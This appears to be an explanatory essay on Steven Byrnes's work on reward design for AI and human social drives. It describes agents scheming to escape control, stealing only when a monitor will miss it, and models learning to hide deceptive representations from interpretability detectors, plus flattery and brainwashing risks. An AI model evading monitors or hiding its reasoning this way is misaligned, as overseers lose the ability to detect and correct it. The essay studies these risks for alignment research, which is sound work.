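Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent also replaced an absent caregiver with a learned model, which predicted the reward she would have given from the agent's position and action in the grid. Byrnes's version computes reward from what the agent believes or imagines, so the reward can change even when nothing visible has. For example, someone who realises an hour after a conversation that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels the reward at that moment.

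The account still has gaps. If the predictor learned only when a person was present, it would get no counterexamples and could end up detecting people everywhere, so the brain would need another source of negative examples. Byrnes calls this description oversimplified. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he says his hypotheses about the brain need much more work, especially experimental data on how neurons connect. He places the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but researchers haven't identified the groups of neurons that he thinks represent friends and enemies. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay by another researcher that discusses Byrnes's work, agrees that researchers have neglected the signals that train the brain. Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals. That proposal supports Byrnes's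 general approach but isn't evidence for his particular circuit.

### Stealing and getting caught

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Nearly all the rewards that researchers give artificial agents are behaviorist, including reward models' scores for chatbots' answers. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that such rewards will eventually produce agents that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. A designer who intends to punish lying or stealing can do so only when someone or something detects it, so in practice the agent is punished for getting caught.

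Suppose a theft earns an agent 1 point, a monitor catches 90% of thefts, and the penalty is 10 points. An agent that steals at every opportunity averages 1 − 9 = −8 points, so it would do better never to steal, which scores 0. But if the agent can tell which thefts the monitor will miss, it can steal only on those occasions and average 0.1 points per opportunity. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would make no difference to this agent, because it is never caught.

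A reward that depends on thoughts could change the calculation, because an unseen thief still knows that it has stolen. If that knowledge subtracts 2 points, the undetected theft earns 1 − 2 = −1. Byrnes similarly imagines being offered a bubble tea for his wife in exchange for the destruction of a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would find out. He thinks this is because just knowing about the aliens' suffering would trigger a negative Sympathy Reward.

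When rewards depend only on behaviour, the obvious remedy is to set traps, known as honeypots, in which an agent seems able to break a rule unseen but is punished if it does. Byrnes favours using traps as a check but doubts that they change what an agent wants. A prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes will still leave if the guards are gone and the door is open, because he has learned which attempts fail but still wants his freedom as much as before. The comparison assumes that the agent already wants to get out, though, and designers would hope to use punishment before such a desire forms.

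Another objection is that "never break the rules" is simpler than "break them only when nobody will notice", so an agent might learn the simpler rule. Byrnes answers that agents already learn rules with exceptions when the exceptions bring more reward. In Pac-Man, they can learn to avoid ghosts except when the ghosts turn blue. This reply works only if the agent has sometimes gained by breaking a rule undetected. Byrnes thinks that is inevitable, because no supervisor catches every borderline case.

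In the comments on the post, one reader argued that supervisors only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes, and that each generation of trustworthy AI assistants could help supervise the next. Byrnes softened parts of his post in response but maintained that even occasional success in exploiting mistakes would give the agent the wrong desire. He compared the agent to a child who enjoys climbing trees and says he would like to go to outer space. It is easy to keep the child out of a rocket but very hard to stop him from wanting to go.

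The same commenter pointed out that training reinforces only actions that lead to reward within a limited period, so it should encourage an attempt to gain power only if the attempt succeeds within that period. Byrnes replied that an agent able to plan can want things far beyond its training, just as his ten-year-old has a thirty-year career plan. Training with MONA, which stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions, would reduce the danger, but he rejects it mainly because he expects it to make agents less capable.

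Existing chatbots don't settle the matter. Byrnes agrees that training them on people's preferences hasn't made them want to launch coups, but he attributes this to weak reinforcement learning. In July 2026 he was still arguing that most of their ability comes from learning to predict text. He also points out that some models trained on automatically checked answers lie and cheat, but says such obvious lies aren't the failure he predicts.

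Byrnes's argument shows that a reward based only on behaviour can't distinguish honesty from successful deception. Which of the two an agent learns also depends on how it generalises from limited experience, so the exchange supports the commenter's more cautious view that Byrnes should conclude only that scheming might happen.

### Gaming the readout

Another commenter pointed out that the argument also applies to imperfect rewards for thoughts. Punishing thoughts about stealing teaches an agent to avoid thoughts that the readout recognises as stealing. The agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity as well as the external ones. Byrnes partly agreed, accepting that the argument applies to at least some rewards based on internal states, such as curiosity.

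Researchers have raised the same concern about language models. Developers can sometimes detect what a model is representing by examining its activations, the numbers that pass through its network. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Byrnes discusses using such readings in training. He quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique". Byrnes thinks it deserves its bad reputation but defends it under certain conditions.

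Suppose a model has two ways of representing a plan to deceive someone, and the detector recognises only one. If the model uses each representation in 5% of its answers, the detector flags 5% of answers and misses another 5%. Training against the detector might eliminate the representation it recognises while the other rises to 10%. The detector would then find no deception, although the model would deceive people as often as before. The developers would also have lost a tool for auditing the model.

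This loss worries many safety researchers, but *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues for studying the technique. Some people oppose even the research because they expect leading AI companies to adopt the technique and break their own safety tools. The post considers this less likely than they do, because the companies' highly optimised training systems would be very difficult to change.

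The danger depends partly on what the reward can change. If it adjusts the same network that the detector reads, training can directly change how that network represents a bad thought, so that the detector misses it. If the network learns only by predicting the world, and the reward affects only which plans the agent prefers, the pressure is less direct. But the agent might still learn to steer its attention away from thoughts that are punished.

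People seem to do this with Approval Reward. Byrnes lists several ways to escape the discomfort of someone's disapproval without behaving better. A person can avoid thinking about the critic, decide the critic is unimportant or an enemy, or believe the critic is pleased. Someone whose friends dislike their hobby may stop mentioning it or find new friends. An artificial agent that could change whom it regarded as a friend would have the same options.

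There is little experimental evidence so far, and no one appears to have built an agent with Approval Reward and shown that it works. Curiosity rewards, like those of the virtual infant that kept engaging its caregiver, show that an agent can learn from a signal about its own internal state. But curiosity doesn't require the agent to recognise what another person feels, and Byrnes thinks it makes an agent harder to control. Goodfire's *Intentional design* argues that developers could learn to steer a model while it trains instead of testing it afterwards and starting again, but this is still an aim and doesn't show that the readout would remain reliable.

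### Whether to build it in

By July 2026, Byrnes was tentatively recommending a version of these drives. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* assumes that someone has used methods similar to the brain's to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to invent technologies and carry out complex projects. It also assumes that attempts to halt such work have failed and that other groups will soon catch up. In that case, he would give the AGI Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and omit the two rewards for hostility. He calls this his favourite plan, but only because the alternatives seem worse, and he expects it to fail. Without new techniques, he expects a superintelligent AI to lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefits it, as he argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026).

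Sympathy Reward alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent that cared only about people's pleasure might strap everyone to a table and drug them. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would counteract this by making the agent proud of respecting people's wishes. He doesn't know how to balance the two, since sympathy overwhelms pride if it is too strong and has no effect if it is too weak.

A simple desire for approval would bring its own problems. Byrnes expects an agent that wants immediate approval to flatter people, as some chatbots already do, and one that wants long-term approval to brainwash them. He also observes that powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers, partly because approval from important people is especially rewarding. An agent might likewise flatter whichever person its designers had made most important to it.

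Byrnes therefore wants the agent to take pride in being honest, not just in seeming honest. People sometimes care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and an agent motivated this way couldn't improve its standing by manipulating the observer. He worries that people's honesty may depend on a small chance of being found out, which a very powerful AI could eliminate. As evidence against this, he notes that he dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't mind, and that he will happily annoy someone by disagreeing if he is confident he is right.

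The agent would also have to acquire the right kind of pride. Byrnes illustrates two routes with Bob, a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may take up wine because people he admires love it, or he may love wine first, come to admire people who know about it, and take pride in resembling them. An agent that learned honesty from an admired supervisor would get the supervisor's approval whether it was honest or only seemed so, and Byrnes expects it to learn to seem honest first. He prefers to start by giving the agent an innate dislike of confusion. The agent might then come to admire people who discover things and explain them clearly, and take pride in doing the same, even when its conclusions were unwelcome.

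Byrnes explains his own temperament this way, and he acknowledges that familiarity may be part of the appeal. The plan also relies on a mechanism he doesn't yet understand, by which a person's excitement about a subject affects how they imagine others reacting to it. He would still have the agent seek approval from real people, since they are the ones who need to hear its conclusions.

To build such an agent, designers would have to find its concepts of human emotions, make sure it used them when thinking about people, and connect them to the reward. One approach is to let the agent watch large numbers of videos and then label the relevant concepts inside it. To select whose approval counts, designers could use a program that recognises those people on video. But if designers kept updating the labels, the agent would eventually find situations in which the labels no longer matched what the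 designers meant. If they stopped updating them, the labels would lose their meaning as the agent learned and its concepts changed. The paused predictor in the account of human social drives also has this second problem.

Leaving out hostility may be difficult too. Byrnes suspects that an agent without spite might be worse at simulating spiteful people's feelings, and might need a little spite itself, perhaps only during training. One commenter thought that the processes that produce friendship also tend to produce enmity, and that agents would resist attempts to separate the two more strongly as they became more capable. Another preferred to make agents so averse to risk that they would take a small, certain payment over a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied that such an agent would have the same reason to accept a payment for telling people what they wanted to hear.

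Byrnes's main reason for optimism is that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGI should be able to as well. A related idea appears in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), which discusses the researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for agents that do only what their supervisors would want. Byrnes doubts that Christiano's training methods would produce them. In the discussion of that work, a commenter questioned whether people provide the proof Byrnes needs. If caring about approval makes people less capable, they don't show that an agent can have this motive without becoming less capable too.

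People also vary widely, and Byrnes wants an agent that resembles only some of them. He plans to study how differences in innate drives lead some adults to care about the truth and others to care about telling people what they want to hear. One reader warned that there is so little research connecting personality to genes or brain circuits that Byrnes might have to start almost from scratch.
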